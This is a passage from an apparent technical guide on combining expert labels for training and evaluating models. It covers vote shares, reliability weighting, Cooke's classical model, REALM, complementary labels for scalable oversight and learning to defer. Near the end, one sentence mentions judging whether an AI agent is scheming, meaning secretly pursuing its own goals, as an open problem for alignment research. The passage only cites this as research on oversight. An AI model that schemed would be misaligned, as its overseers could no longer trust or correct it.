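| IEMOCAP | 0.583 | 0.221 |
| M3ED | 0.578 | 0.184 |
| EmoWOZ | 0.180 | 0.069 |

In each collection, the second label added less than 40% as much as the first. But these figures measure how well labels predict another person's opinion, not how well they identify the correct diagnosis.

A model can't average out errors in the test labels used to score it, as it can with errors in training labels. It therefore often makes sense to collect one label for most training cases and several for every test case.

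### Training on every label

Developers who have several labels per case can calculate the training loss for each label separately and take the average, instead of merging the labels first. With the standard logarithmic loss, this is the same as training with the vote shares as soft labels.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) argue in *How many labelers do you have?* that merging labels throws away useful information. If 70% of experts would call a certain kind of slide atypical, a model trained on every label learns a probability of 70%. A model trained on the majority vote of three experts learns 78%, and one trained on the majority vote of 11 learns 92%. A model trained on majority votes may still choose the right class, but it becomes more overconfident as the panel grows.

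Merging can also slow learning. In their theory, if the model correctly describes how the experts make errors, the variance of the learned decision boundary is roughly proportional to 1/m when the model is trained on all the labels from m experts, but to 1/√m when it is trained on majority votes. Going from one expert to nine would therefore cut the variance to about a ninth with all the labels and to about a third with majority votes. In their experiments on two real datasets and one partly simulated one, models trained on majority votes were less well calibrated and made more classification errors than models trained on all the labels.

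The theory also supports voting when the model's assumptions about expert errors are wrong. In that case, adding experts still reduces the variance if the model trains on votes, but no longer does if it trains on every label. The theory assumes that the experts apply the same rule with independent random errors, so it doesn't cover a panel with shared mistakes or different standards.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. Voting lowers the error rate of the labels but leaves fewer labels to train on. They find that keeping labels separate is better when annotators make many errors or when there are few annotators per case. Their theory compares upper limits on the models' errors, so it suggests which method is safer but doesn't guarantee which will produce the more accurate model. Their experiments support the theory.

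Expert panels are often small, which can favor keeping their labels separate, but their error rates are often low, which can favor merging them. If three experts are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, so merging may do little harm. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the vote is still wrong 35% of the time, which strengthens the case for keeping the labels separate.

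A developer who isn't sure whether to merge the labels can train one model on merged labels and another on individual ones, then compare the results on verified cases, but only if the individual labels still exist. Cheng and colleagues recommend that datasets include the original noisy labels, since users can merge them later. Aubreville and colleagues published each pathologist's label alongside the final one, so a developer can leave out the disputed cells or give them less weight.

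## Weighting experts by their reliability

A majority vote gives every expert on a panel equal influence. Developers who know how often each expert is right can give the better ones more weight and get more accurate labels. They rarely know this, so they estimate it from seniority, confidence, consistency, agreement with colleagues or a test with known answers. Only the test measures accuracy directly, but a short test can produce weights that make the labels less accurate than a majority vote would.

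### The best weights when accuracy is known

Suppose a question has two equally likely answers and the experts make errors independently. An expert who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of their answer by p/(1 − p). Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the best rule gives each expert the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

and picks the answer with the larger total. With natural logarithms, an expert who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 75% of the time has a weight of 1.10. If the 95% expert answers "malignant" and two 75% experts answer "benign", the totals are 2.94 and 2.20, so the single expert wins. The odds are 19 to 9, which means the answer "malignant" is right 68% of the time. A third 75% expert on the other side would bring the total for "benign" to 3.30 and reverse the result.

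For this panel of three, a majority vote is right 91.9% of the time and the weighted vote 95.0%. An expert who guesses has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their vote counts towards the other answer.

### Seniority, confidence and consistency

Seniority is the easiest evidence of reliability to collect. Projects assign weights directly from job titles, years of practice or caseloads, for example by giving a professor two votes or the final say. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019) warn in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* that the link between such credentials and accuracy is often poorly understood and depends on the context.

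In the breast biopsy study by Elmore and colleagues, the pathologists with the most breast cases matched the reference diagnosis 80% of the time, and those with the fewest matched it 72% of the time. If these were accuracies on a two-way question, the weights would be 1.39 and 0.94, so a vote from one of the busiest pathologists would count about one and a half times as much as a vote from one of the least busy. If one of the busiest had the final say over two of the least busy, the labels would be 80% accurate, while an unweighted majority vote of the three would be 84% accurate if their errors were independent.

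Unlike seniority, confidence can vary from case to case. If experts state how likely they are to be right, a project can put those probabilities into the log-odds formula. But an expert who claims 99% certainty and is right 80% of the time gets a weight of 4.60 instead of 1.39, enough to outvote two colleagues who each accurately claim 90%. Developers can correct for this by checking how often each expert's "99%" answers are right, but this requires verified cases.

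Koriat (2015) notes that on many two-way questions, especially perceptual ones, people are generally more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. In an earlier experiment, reported in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who never spoke to each other and took the more confident person's answer to each question. This worked as well as letting pairs talk had in previous research. However, people's confidence depended on how widely others shared their answer, not on whether it was correct. On questions that most people got wrong, taking the more confident person's answer gave worse results than taking the better individual's. Similarly, radiologists who all believe that smooth nodules are harmless would probably be confident in that judgement even when it was wrong.

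Measuring an expert's self-consistency requires only a few repeated cases. *Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) reports that eye doctors who graded the same retinal photograph twice gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time. When two grades differ, at least one is wrong, so these doctors' average accuracy across both readings was at most (1 + 0.707)/2, or about 85%.

An expert who labels repeated cases consistently is not necessarily accurate. A radiologist who calls every smooth nodule benign will do so again next month, and weighting by consistency would reward that mistake. Sylolypavan and colleagues filtered the Glasgow consultants by learnability, which has the same weakness. Repeated cases can therefore help identify careless experts, but they are less useful for ranking careful ones.

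### Agreement with colleagues

Kurvers and colleagues tested whether experts who agree more with their peers are also more accurate. In theory they should be, because when errors on a question with two possible answers are independent, the more accurate of two experts agrees more often with any third expert who does better than guessing. For the same reason, an accurate model can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other.

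The researchers measured each person's average agreement with everyone else in four existing datasets, then compared it with that person's accuracy on questions whose answers later became known. The last column gives the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy.

| Task | People | Cases | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer on mammograms | 101 radiologists | 155 | 0.56 |
| Melanoma on skin images | 40 dermatologists | 108 | 0.83 |
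| Geopolitical forecasts | 90 forecasters | 94 | 0.84 |
| Which of two cities is larger | 99 people | 1,000 | 0.84 |

Twenty to 30 decisions per person were enough to identify the better performers. Groups of three whose members agreed more also reached more accurate majority votes. Accurate people tended to give the same answers, while inaccurate people made different mistakes.

Agreement can even yield numerical weights. Write d for twice the agreement rate minus 1. With three experts who make independent errors at the same rate for both answers, and who all do better than guessing, expert A's accuracy follows from

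2p_A − 1 = √(d_AB × d_AC / d_BC)

In the panel above, the best expert agrees with each colleague on 72.5% of cases, and the two colleagues agree with each other on 62.5%. The formula gives √(0.45 × 0.45 / 0.25) = 0.9, so p is 95%, the correct value.

Both methods become unreliable when experts share errors. In the previous section's example, A and B always gave the same answer and were right 80% of the time, while C made independent errors and was right 90% of the time. C agreed with each of them on only 74% of cases, so C had the lowest average agreement and appeared to be the least accurate of the three. Kurvers and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between agreement and accuracy can fail when some subgroups are more alike than others, although they found no sign of this in their data. They also found that agreement did not identify the people who got a question right when the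 majority got it wrong.

The method also helps little when the experts are similar in ability. This may be why, in Wilm and colleagues' experiment on dividing cells, selecting pathologists by their agreement with the majority made almost no difference.

### A short test can do harm

Testing experts on cases with verified answers avoids the problem of shared errors, because an expert who shares a popular mistake loses marks for it. But verified cases are scarce, and a short test can make an expert look more reliable than they are. An expert who is right 75% of the time has a 24% chance of getting at least nine out of ten questions right.

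The table shows how much this matters for two panels of three independent experts. The weights come from the log-odds formula, with each expert's accuracy estimated as (correct answers + 1) / (questions + 2) to avoid infinite weights. Experts who get at most half the questions right have zero weight.

| Test questions | One expert 95% accurate, two 75% | All three 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain vote) | 91.9% | 89.6% |
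| 5 | 91.8% | 85.6% |
| 10 | 93.0% | 85.6% |
| 20 | 93.9% | 87.7% |
| Accuracy known exactly | 95.0% | 89.6% |

In the unequal panel, a five-question test does not improve the labels, and a ten-question test gives about a third of the possible gain. When the experts are equally good, weighting them by their test results makes the labels worse. With ten questions, about 40% of the time one of the three experts gets enough weight by luck to overrule the other two, and the panel loses the benefit of voting.

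A developer can reduce this risk by moving every estimate towards the panel's average, and moving it further when the test is short. The test cases also need to resemble the cases the experts will label, because pathologists who do well on obvious cancers may differ widely on atypia.

### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts have the most experience with testing experts. They often need experts to estimate quantities that nobody can measure in time, such as the effect of a future volcanic eruption. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke and colleagues developed a method, now called the *classical model* of structured expert judgement, for combining such estimates.

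Each expert first answers *seed questions*, often about ten, on quantities in their field that the organisers know or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert typically gives a median and a 90% range, whose ends should have the true value below them 5% and 95% of the time. The expert then receives two scores:

- *Calibration* measures whether the true values fall where they should. About 5% should lie below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. The score is a p-value, the chance that an expert whose probabilities were accurate would do at least this badly.
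- *Information* measures how concentrated the expert's estimates are, compared with a flat distribution over the span of all the experts' answers. Narrow ranges score higher.

An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The organisers choose the cut-off that gives the combined estimate the best score on the seed questions. They then average the experts' probability distributions using these weights.

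Here is an example with ten seed questions and assumed information scores.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the range | 1 | 3 |
| True values in the lower part | 4 | 2 |
| True values in the upper part | 4 | 2 |
| True values above the range | 1 | 3 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.83 | 0.0036 |

Expert B gives more precise answers, but six of the ten true values fall outside B's ranges. Expert A therefore gets 99.6% of the weight. Such lopsided results are normal. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examines 33 professional studies with 4 to 21 experts each. On average (geometric mean), the best expert's calibration score was 890,000 times the worst expert's.

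### Does the classical model beat equal weights?

The classical model beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when scored on the same seed questions used to set its weights. This test favors the classical model, because its weights were calculated from the answers to those questions. A fairer test is to calculate the weights from some of the seed questions and score the result on the others. Colson and Cooke review several such tests by other researchers and add their own.

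| Researchers | Studies | Questions held back | Result for performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | 14 | One at a time | Better in 9, which could be chance |
| Lin and Cheng, 2008 | 28 | One at a time | Significantly better |
| Lin and Cheng, 2009 | 40 | One at a time | No significant difference |
| Cooke | 13 | Half | Better in 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | 62 | Every possible split | Significantly better |
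| Colson and Cooke | 33 | About 20% | Better in 26 |

Colson and Cooke argue that holding back one question at a time biases the test against performance weights. In their example, one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as likely to be right, which lowers the combined chance of tails to 32% when the held-back result is a tail. Removing a head likewise lowers the combined chance of heads to 32%. The bias is real, but the example also shows how much a single question can change the weights.

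On the held-back questions, Colson and Cooke's weighted estimates were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. The weighted estimates scored higher overall because the final score multiplies informativeness by calibration. An analyst who cares mainly about calibration might still prefer equal weights, although Colson and Cooke consider the loss small. With ten seed questions, each test also has only two questions for measuring calibration.

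Part of the benefit comes from asking experts for ranges rather than only single estimates. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of producing a single best estimate, using 49 studies and 516 experts. Taking the median of the experts' combined distributions was 58% better than averaging their medians when the distributions were weighted by reliability, and 29% better when they were weighted equally.

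Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring much benefit because the expertise that matters is so hard to measure. Cooke (2015) replied, in an article with the same title, that their evaluation had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Those data can't settle the whole dispute. Cross-validation shows that experts' performance on some seed questions, which have known answers, predicts their performance on other seed questions. But Bolger and Rowe's doubt also applies to the questions the organisers want answered, and the answers to those seldom become known.

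Hanea and Nane acknowledge in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* that the model is also laborious. A labelling project would have to adapt it, since most annotators choose a category instead of giving a range. For seed questions, the project would use cases with a biopsy result or another verified answer, mixed in with the rest.

### Learning the weights while training the model

Without verified answers, developers can use the model itself to judge the experts. Dawid and Skene's method estimates error rates from the labels alone and ignores what is in the scans. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, added a classifier that sees each case's features and learns at the same time. Starting from the vote shares, their method repeats three steps:

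1. Estimate each expert's *sensitivity* (the share of malignant cases they call malignant) and *specificity* (the share of benign cases they call benign).
2. Train the classifier on the current label probabilities.
3. Recalculate each case's probability of malignancy from the classifier's prediction and the experts' answers.

In the third step, the classifier's prediction counts as one more vote. If it gives a nodule a 90% chance of being malignant, it adds 2.20 to the log-odds, the same amount as a malignant vote from an expert who is right 90% of the time.

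An expert's vote can count for more in one direction than in the other. If a radiologist detects only 60% of malignant nodules but correctly labels 99% of benign ones, an answer of "malignant" adds log(0.60/0.01) = 4.09 to the log-odds of malignancy, while "benign" subtracts only log(0.99/0.40) = 0.91. The difference between these two contributions is the sum of the log-odds of sensitivity and specificity, which Raykar and colleagues identify as the expert's weight.

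They tested the method on 2,115 regions of mammograms with biopsy results, using simulated labels from two good radiologists and three who were little better than guessing. A classifier trained with the method had an AUC of 0.913, compared with 0.882 when trained on majority votes and 0.915 when trained on the biopsy results. Estimating the labels first and training the classifier afterwards gave an AUC of 0.884.

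In a test with four real radiologists and 75 breast lesions, the classifier trained with the new method had an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.828 when trained on majority votes and 0.909 when trained on biopsy results. The improvement over majority votes is encouraging, but a gap of 0.05 could be chance with so few lesions. The estimated labels themselves were hardly more accurate than majority votes (AUC 0.944 against 0.937).

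The method assumes that experts make independent errors, which Raykar and colleagues admit is not true in general. The classifier doesn't correct errors that the experts share, because it learns from the same experts. If most of the experts miss smooth malignant nodules, the classifier will learn to miss them too, and its predictions will count against the label of the one radiologist who catches them.

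### A separate output for each doctor

Guan and colleagues kept each doctor's grades separate during training. They used 126,522 retinal photographs, each graded for diabetic eye disease by some of 54 doctors. Thirty doctors had graded at least 1,000 images each, and the researchers treated the rest as a single 31st doctor. Their model used one image network for all 31, with a separate output layer to predict each doctor's grades. They trained each output layer only on images that its doctor had graded.

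For a new photograph, the network predicts the grade each doctor would give and averages the predictions. In a second stage, Guan and colleagues learned a weight for each simulated doctor. For each image, they compared the weighted predictions for the doctors who had *not* graded it with the grades it had received.

The table shows the error rates on 3,547 test images, where three retina specialists had settled the reference grades by discussion.

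| Training method | Error on the five-step scale |
|---|---|
| Average of the doctors' grades | 23.83% |
| Labels re-estimated using each doctor's reliability | 23.74% |
| Separate outputs, equal weights | 21.86% |
| Separate outputs, learned weights | 20.58% |
| Separate outputs, weights that vary with the image | 20.63% |

About 60% of the total improvement came from predicting each doctor's answers separately with equal weights, and the rest came from learning the weights. Guan and colleagues suggest that predicting each doctor's answer gives the network more information to learn from than predicting their average. Letting the weights depend on the image did not help, perhaps because the doctors were too similar in ability.

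The learned weights still depend on agreement with colleagues, because no verified grades were used to learn them. One advantage over a simple agreement score is that a simulated doctor whose mistakes differ from the others' can gain weight by improving the average.

### One label per example

Many projects can afford only one label per case, so there is nothing to merge and no direct way to compare the experts. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, fine-tune language models on such data, using only the identity of the annotator who gave each label. Their method treats each label as coming either from the model's own prediction or from a random guess:

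P(label) = β × (model's probability for that label) + (1 − β)/K

K is the number of possible answers, and β is the annotator's expertise, between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model and every annotator's β together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. If every β is 1, this is ordinary training.

Suppose a question has four options and the model gives option B a 3% chance. If an annotator with β = 0.9 chooses B, the formula gives this label a probability of 0.027 + 0.025 = 0.052. The first term, which comes from the model, is 52% of the total, so the label's gradient is 52% of its usual size. If an annotator with β = 0.1 chooses B, the probability is 0.003 + 0.225 = 0.228 and the gradient is only 1.3% of its usual size. An annotator's β falls if they repeatedly contradict what the model has learned from everyone else's labels, so the model's predictions in effect replace the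 missing labels from other annotators.

Ghiasvand and colleagues first used four datasets with real annotators. From each, they kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the verified answers, which exaggerates the differences between people. The table shows the accuracy of a model with 250 million parameters trained on one label per example.

| Task | Possible answers | Ordinary training | REALM |
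|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attacks on Wikipedia | 2 | 84.7% | 92.4% |
| Toxic comments on Wikipedia | 3 | 63.7% | 67.8% |
| Tone of film reviews | 2 | 84.2% | 87.0% |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 7 | 62.1% | 62.5% |

The first three datasets used crowd workers of very uneven quality. On these, REALM also beat majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method when the researchers kept several labels per example. REALM made no real difference on the Reddit comments, which trained raters of similar ability had labelled. A panel of qualified specialists probably resembles those raters more than it resembles the crowd workers.

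### REALM when its assumptions fail

The other tests used simulated annotators on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In the hardest version, one annotator was right 90% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. Those two were worse than random, since guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, though Ghiasvand and colleagues call them "near-random". Across all versions, REALM beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 comparisons, by 5 points on average.

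REALM assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the other options. Ghiasvand and colleagues ran two tests in which this assumption was false. In one, annotators favoured a particular neighbouring option when they were wrong. In the other, each annotator's wrong answers were always a fixed number of places from the right one, so the errors were completely predictable. They report that errors of the second kind reduced REALM's average advantage with the largest model from 17 points to 5.

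Much of that drop seems to come from the set-up. The fixed shifts were one, two and three places, wrapping from the last option to the first. A shift of three leads back to the right answer on a question with three options, as does a shift of two on a question with two options. On two of the five datasets, one "unreliable" annotator was therefore always right. The table gives REALM's average advantage, in percentage points, over the other three datasets.

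| Wrong answers | 80 million parameters | 250 million | 780 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 5.8 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Mostly a neighbouring option | 4.7 | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| A fixed shift for each annotator | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

REALM therefore works well on predictable errors, at least when each annotator makes different ones. On the three-option biomedical questions, the faulty set-up left between 67% and 93% of the labels correct, and REALM did worse than ordinary training in seven of nine comparisons, by up to 4 points. That dataset had only 450 training examples, but many expert projects are just as small and have mostly correct labels.

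Two-option questions are difficult for a different reason. If two of three annotators are usually wrong, a model that always gives the wrong answer fits most of the labels. On the two-option dataset, the 250-million-parameter model reached 65.7% accuracy when β could change quickly and only 40.9% when it changed slowly. A developer without verified answers would probably choose the slower setting, because the less accurate model matches more of the noisy labels.

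The learned values of β usually rank the annotators correctly, but they differ from the annotators' accuracies. An annotator who guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time and should have a β of zero. One who is right half the time should have a β of 0.33, which is the value REALM learned for such an annotator on one four-option dataset.

REALM also gives each annotator a single β for a whole task, so it can't represent a specialist who is excellent on some questions and poor on others. None of the simulations included annotators who shared the same mistakes. If annotators did share a mistake, the model would learn it, and an expert who avoided it would get a lower β for answering correctly.

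## When no single expert covers the whole question

The methods in the previous section need several experts who can all judge the same kind of case. For some questions, only a handful of people qualify, and others span so many specialties that nobody can answer them alone. Developers can still learn from the available experts by asking each one a narrower question, predicting which expert will be right, saving the experts' time for disputed cases, or building an automated judge that imitates them. Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on simulated experts or panels of two.

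### Why scarce expertise makes noise harder to measure

Suppose ten specialists can read a rare type of scan, and each has time for 50 of the 1,000 scans. If the developers assign the scans at random, any two specialists will share an average of 2.5 scans, far too few for a useful kappa. Giving everyone the same ten scans as a test would help, but the panel could then cover at most 410 different scans instead of 500.

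Even this small overlap disappears when experts work in different fields, because cardiologists label heart cases and oncologists label tumours. Developers could have them label each other's cases, but specialists judge less well outside their own field. In *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003), 32 physicians from four branches of internal medicine each worked through four patient cases. They thought of more diagnoses within their own specialty than outside it, and considered them more probable. *The gaps in specialists’ diagnoses* cites evidence that specialists working outside their field diagnose less efficiently than generalists and provide lower-quality care, even after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

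How often a cardiologist and an oncologist agree on a mixed set of cases is a poor measure of how accurate each is in their own field.

Divided expertise also makes it harder to compare people with models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that a language model scored 61% on a test about laboratory work with human pathogens, against a human reference of 31%. But each human expert answered only questions suited to their own field, while the model answered the whole test. A single biologist answering every question would presumably score below 31%.

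### Asking specialists only about their own field

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to measure a model's accuracy when no one can answer the whole question. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. The method applies to multiple-choice questions with K options, each belonging to a different specialty, such as four diseases that are each treated by a different kind of doctor.

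For each question, the developers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask only whether the answer lies in that specialist's field. If the specialist says yes, the question gets an ordinary label, which is the right answer; otherwise it gets a *complementary label*, which rules out one answer without identifying the right one. For example, a cardiologist may be able to tell that an illness is not cardiac without knowing what it is.

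Let A be the model's true accuracy, and let q be how often the model avoids the rejected option on questions that got a "no". A model that answers correctly always avoids the rejected option. A model that answers wrongly has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options. Because the developers picked the specialist at random, the rejected option is equally likely to be any of these, so the model avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1). Putting the two cases together gives

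q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1) = (A + K − 2)/(K − 1)

and solving for A gives the estimate

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If a model avoids the rejected option on 93.3% of four-option questions, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.933 − 2 = 0.80. The model chose the rejected option 6.7% of the time, but that option is only one of the three wrong ones, so its estimated error rate is three times as high, or about 20%.

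Multiplying by K − 1 also magnifies random variation. With n complementary labels, the variance of the estimate is (A + K − 2)(1 − A)/n, whereas n ordinary labels give A(1 − A)/n. Dividing one by the other gives the number of complementary labels that it takes to replace one ordinary label:

1 + (K − 2)/A

| Model's true accuracy | 4 options | 10 options | 16 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 41 | 71 |
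| 50% | 5 | 17 | 29 |
| 80% | 3.5 | 11 | 18.5 |

Choosing a specialist at random also produces ordinary labels, since one specialist in K will say "yes". With four options and a model that is 80% accurate, 1,000 questions yield about 250 yeses and 750 noes, and the noes provide as much precision as 750/3.5 = 214 ordinary labels. With sixteen options and 20% accuracy, 1,600 questions yield about 100 yeses and 1,500 noes, and the noes provide only as much precision as 21 ordinary labels. Under this procedure, the noes never provide more precision than the yeses. Yin and colleagues therefore combine the estimates from the yeses and the noes, giving more weight to the one with the smaller variance. A project whose specialists can rule options out but never confirm one would need at least twice as many questions for the same precision.

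### Results on benchmarks and agent design

Yin and colleagues estimated the accuracy of two small OpenAI models on standard multiple-choice tests. In the table, the figure after ± is the typical standard deviation of an estimate. The combined estimate adds K − 1 complementary labels for every ordinary one.

| Test | Options | Accuracy on all questions | 300 ordinary labels | 300 complementary labels | Combined |
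|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 |
| GPQA (graduate science)* | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 |
| MATH | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 |
| MATH, step-by-step reasoning | 5 | 83.9% | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 |

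*120 labels instead of 300.

The combined estimate was off by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for ordinary labels alone, which is a small gain for a lot of extra labels. On MMLU-Pro, the 2,700 "no" answers were only as informative as about 240 ordinary labels.

Two other datasets, Japanese companies' financial reports sorted into 16 industries and medical abstracts sorted by type of disease, are closer to how specialists divide their work. On the original 496 financial reports, the estimate of the model's accuracy from "no" answers alone was 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16.5 points, which is too imprecise to be useful. With 3,269 reports, the standard deviation fell to 5.9 points. On the medical abstracts, adding "no" answers to the ordinary labels reduced the standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.7 points.

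No specialist took part in any of these tests. Yin and colleagues generated every "yes" and "no" from the known answers, so the results confirm the arithmetic for specialists who never make mistakes.

Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to design AI agents. Two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, have a language model propose workflows (sequences of prompts and checks), score each one on validation questions and try to improve on the best. They replaced the usual accuracy score with either q or the accuracy estimated from it. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting workflows on separate test questions.

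| Test | ADAS, using q | ADAS, using the estimate | AFlow, using q | AFlow, using the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2% | 42.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| MATH | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Medical abstracts | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

Both programs beat the workflows designed by hand when the better score is used for each program and test. A project without known answers might not be able to tell which score was better. Yin and colleagues attribute the differences between the two scores to the extra noise in the estimate. But the conversion from q magnifies real differences between workflows just as much as noise, and both scores rank the workflows in the same order on the same validation questions. The differences seem more likely to come from luck in separate searches or from how each program uses the size of a score.

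### When a "no" is wrong

The estimate assumes that a specialist's "no" is always right. A short calculation shows how much depends on this. Take four options and a model with a true accuracy of 0.80, and suppose that 5% of the rejected options are in fact correct. On the other 95%, the model avoids the rejected option 93.3% of the time, as before. On the 5%, it avoids the rejected option only when its own answer is wrong, which is 20% of the time:

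q = 0.95 × 0.933 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.897

The estimate is then 3 × 0.897 − 2 = 0.69 instead of 0.80, and collecting more labels would make it more precise without correcting the error. In general, if a share ε of the "no" answers are wrong, the estimate is too low by ε(KA − 1). A developer who knew ε could correct for this, but measuring ε requires verified cases.

If specialists fail to recognise about 16% of the cases in their own field, 5% of their noes will be wrong when there are four options. With sixteen options, only 1% of their answers would be wrong noes, because developers would rarely ask them about a case in their field. But each wrong "no" would distort the estimate more, and the estimate for the same model would be 0.68.

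A 16% miss rate is plausible for hard questions. In *DeepFact* (2026), researchers with doctorates checked claims in AI-written reports on topics from their own specialties. They were right on only 60.8% of a set of difficult claims with known answers.

Specialists can also say "yes" too readily, as the physicians who favoured diagnoses from their own specialty might. Suppose each specialist recognises every case in their own field but also claims 10% of the cases outside it. With four options, 23% of the "yes" answers would be wrong, and with sixteen options 60% would be, though every "no" answer would still be right. A developer who suspects this problem could have a second person check every "yes", or discard the "yes" answers and accept a much less precise estimate.

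The best data on human complementary labels come from crowd workers. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, showed people a photograph with four randomly chosen labels and asked them to pick one that did not apply. Across four datasets, 2.8% to 5.2% of the answers were wrong. The error rate was 3.9% on photographs from ten categories, where someone guessing would be wrong only 10% of the time.

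These errors greatly reduced the accuracy of models trained on the labels. With one standard method, an image classifier reached 64.2% accuracy when trained on simulated complementary labels without errors, but 34.8% when trained on the human ones. Training on ordinary labels gave 82.8%. Removing the wrong labels closed most of the accuracy gap between simulated and human labels.

Each complementary label carries little information because it rules out only one category. With ten categories and no errors, annotators reject each wrong category about 11% of the time and never reject the right one. With 3.9% errors, they reject each wrong category 10.7% of the time and the right one 3.9% of the time, so the right category stands out much less.

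The workers also preferred to reject certain categories, such as "airplane" and "automobile", although *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) suggests that they spread their choices more evenly than AI models did. Wang and colleagues found that this preference had little effect on accuracy but made some methods more prone to overfitting. Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the option themselves.

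### Overlapping fields and open-ended questions

The procedure needs exactly one specialist to be responsible for each right answer, but real specialties overlap. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* gives the example of IgG4-related disease, a rare inflammatory condition that can look like cancer or an autoimmune disorder. Patients often see several specialists and have unnecessary surgery or treatment before anyone identifies it. If every specialist assumes such a case belongs to someone else, they will all say "no". If two consider it theirs, both will say "yes", although the scoring allows only one right answer.

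Developers who ask one specialist per question won't notice when a case would get no "yes" or more than one. They could count such cases in a small sample by asking all K specialists about each one. This would also give the specialists some cases in common, which they don't have when questions are divided by expertise.

Open-ended questions have no list of options to divide among specialists. Yin and colleagues suggest that developers can sometimes create one. When software fails, for example, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether the fault is in theirs. But some faults occur only when two components that work correctly on their own are combined, and then every engineer could truthfully say "no".

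Research questions are even harder to divide. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses schemes that split a difficult task into parts small enough for one person to judge. One part might be to decide how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts could disagree about that too, and a mistake would undermine any safety argument that relied on the experiment. Splitting the task helps only if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, which the paper treats as an open question for alignment research.

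### Predicting which expert to consult

A system that models each expert's strengths can send each case to someone likely to get it right. In *learning to defer*, a model either answers a case itself or passes it to an expert. Training such a system normally requires many labels from every expert.

Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, reduce this requirement. Their system takes a few images with each expert's answers and the correct ones, and uses them to predict whether that expert would be right on any other image. It then generates an artificial label for every image in the training set, using the correct label if it predicts that the expert would be right and a random wrong label otherwise. The researchers train the deferral model on these labels.

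They tested this with ten simulated experts. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of photograph, each expert always recognised eight categories and always got the other two wrong. With 100 labels per expert, the combined system was about 89% accurate, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and 82% for the experts alone. A version that treated all experts alike reached 85.8%. On traffic signs from 43 categories, 86 labels per expert raised accuracy from 74.8% to 92.9%. The system also worked for experts whose labels it had not seen in training, once it had 50 examples of their decisions.

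The benefit depends heavily on the experts' ability. The next table shows the change in accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percentage points, compared with the classifier alone. The range in the middle column covers two versions of the method.

| Categories each expert knows | System that adapts to each expert | System that treats all experts alike |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | −3.6 to −0.9 | −11.8 |
| 5 of 10 | +4.4 to +4.9 | −3.8 |
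| 8 of 10 | +12.7 to +12.9 | +9.3 |

A perfect system would never lose accuracy, because it could ignore the experts whenever they were likely to be wrong. The losses with weak experts show that the system sometimes deferred when it should not have.

The simulated experts were also unusually easy to learn. Each one was always right or always wrong on a category, so a single example would reveal which. Ramgolam and colleagues say that their method needs a clean starting set, in which each expert is consistently right or wrong on similar cases. Human specialists are often inconsistent. Pathologists in the breast biopsy study, for example, often changed a diagnosis of atypia when they reread the slide. The method saves experts' time, but it still needs a large verified dataset because it uses the correct answer for every training image.

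### Sending experts the cases on which models disagree

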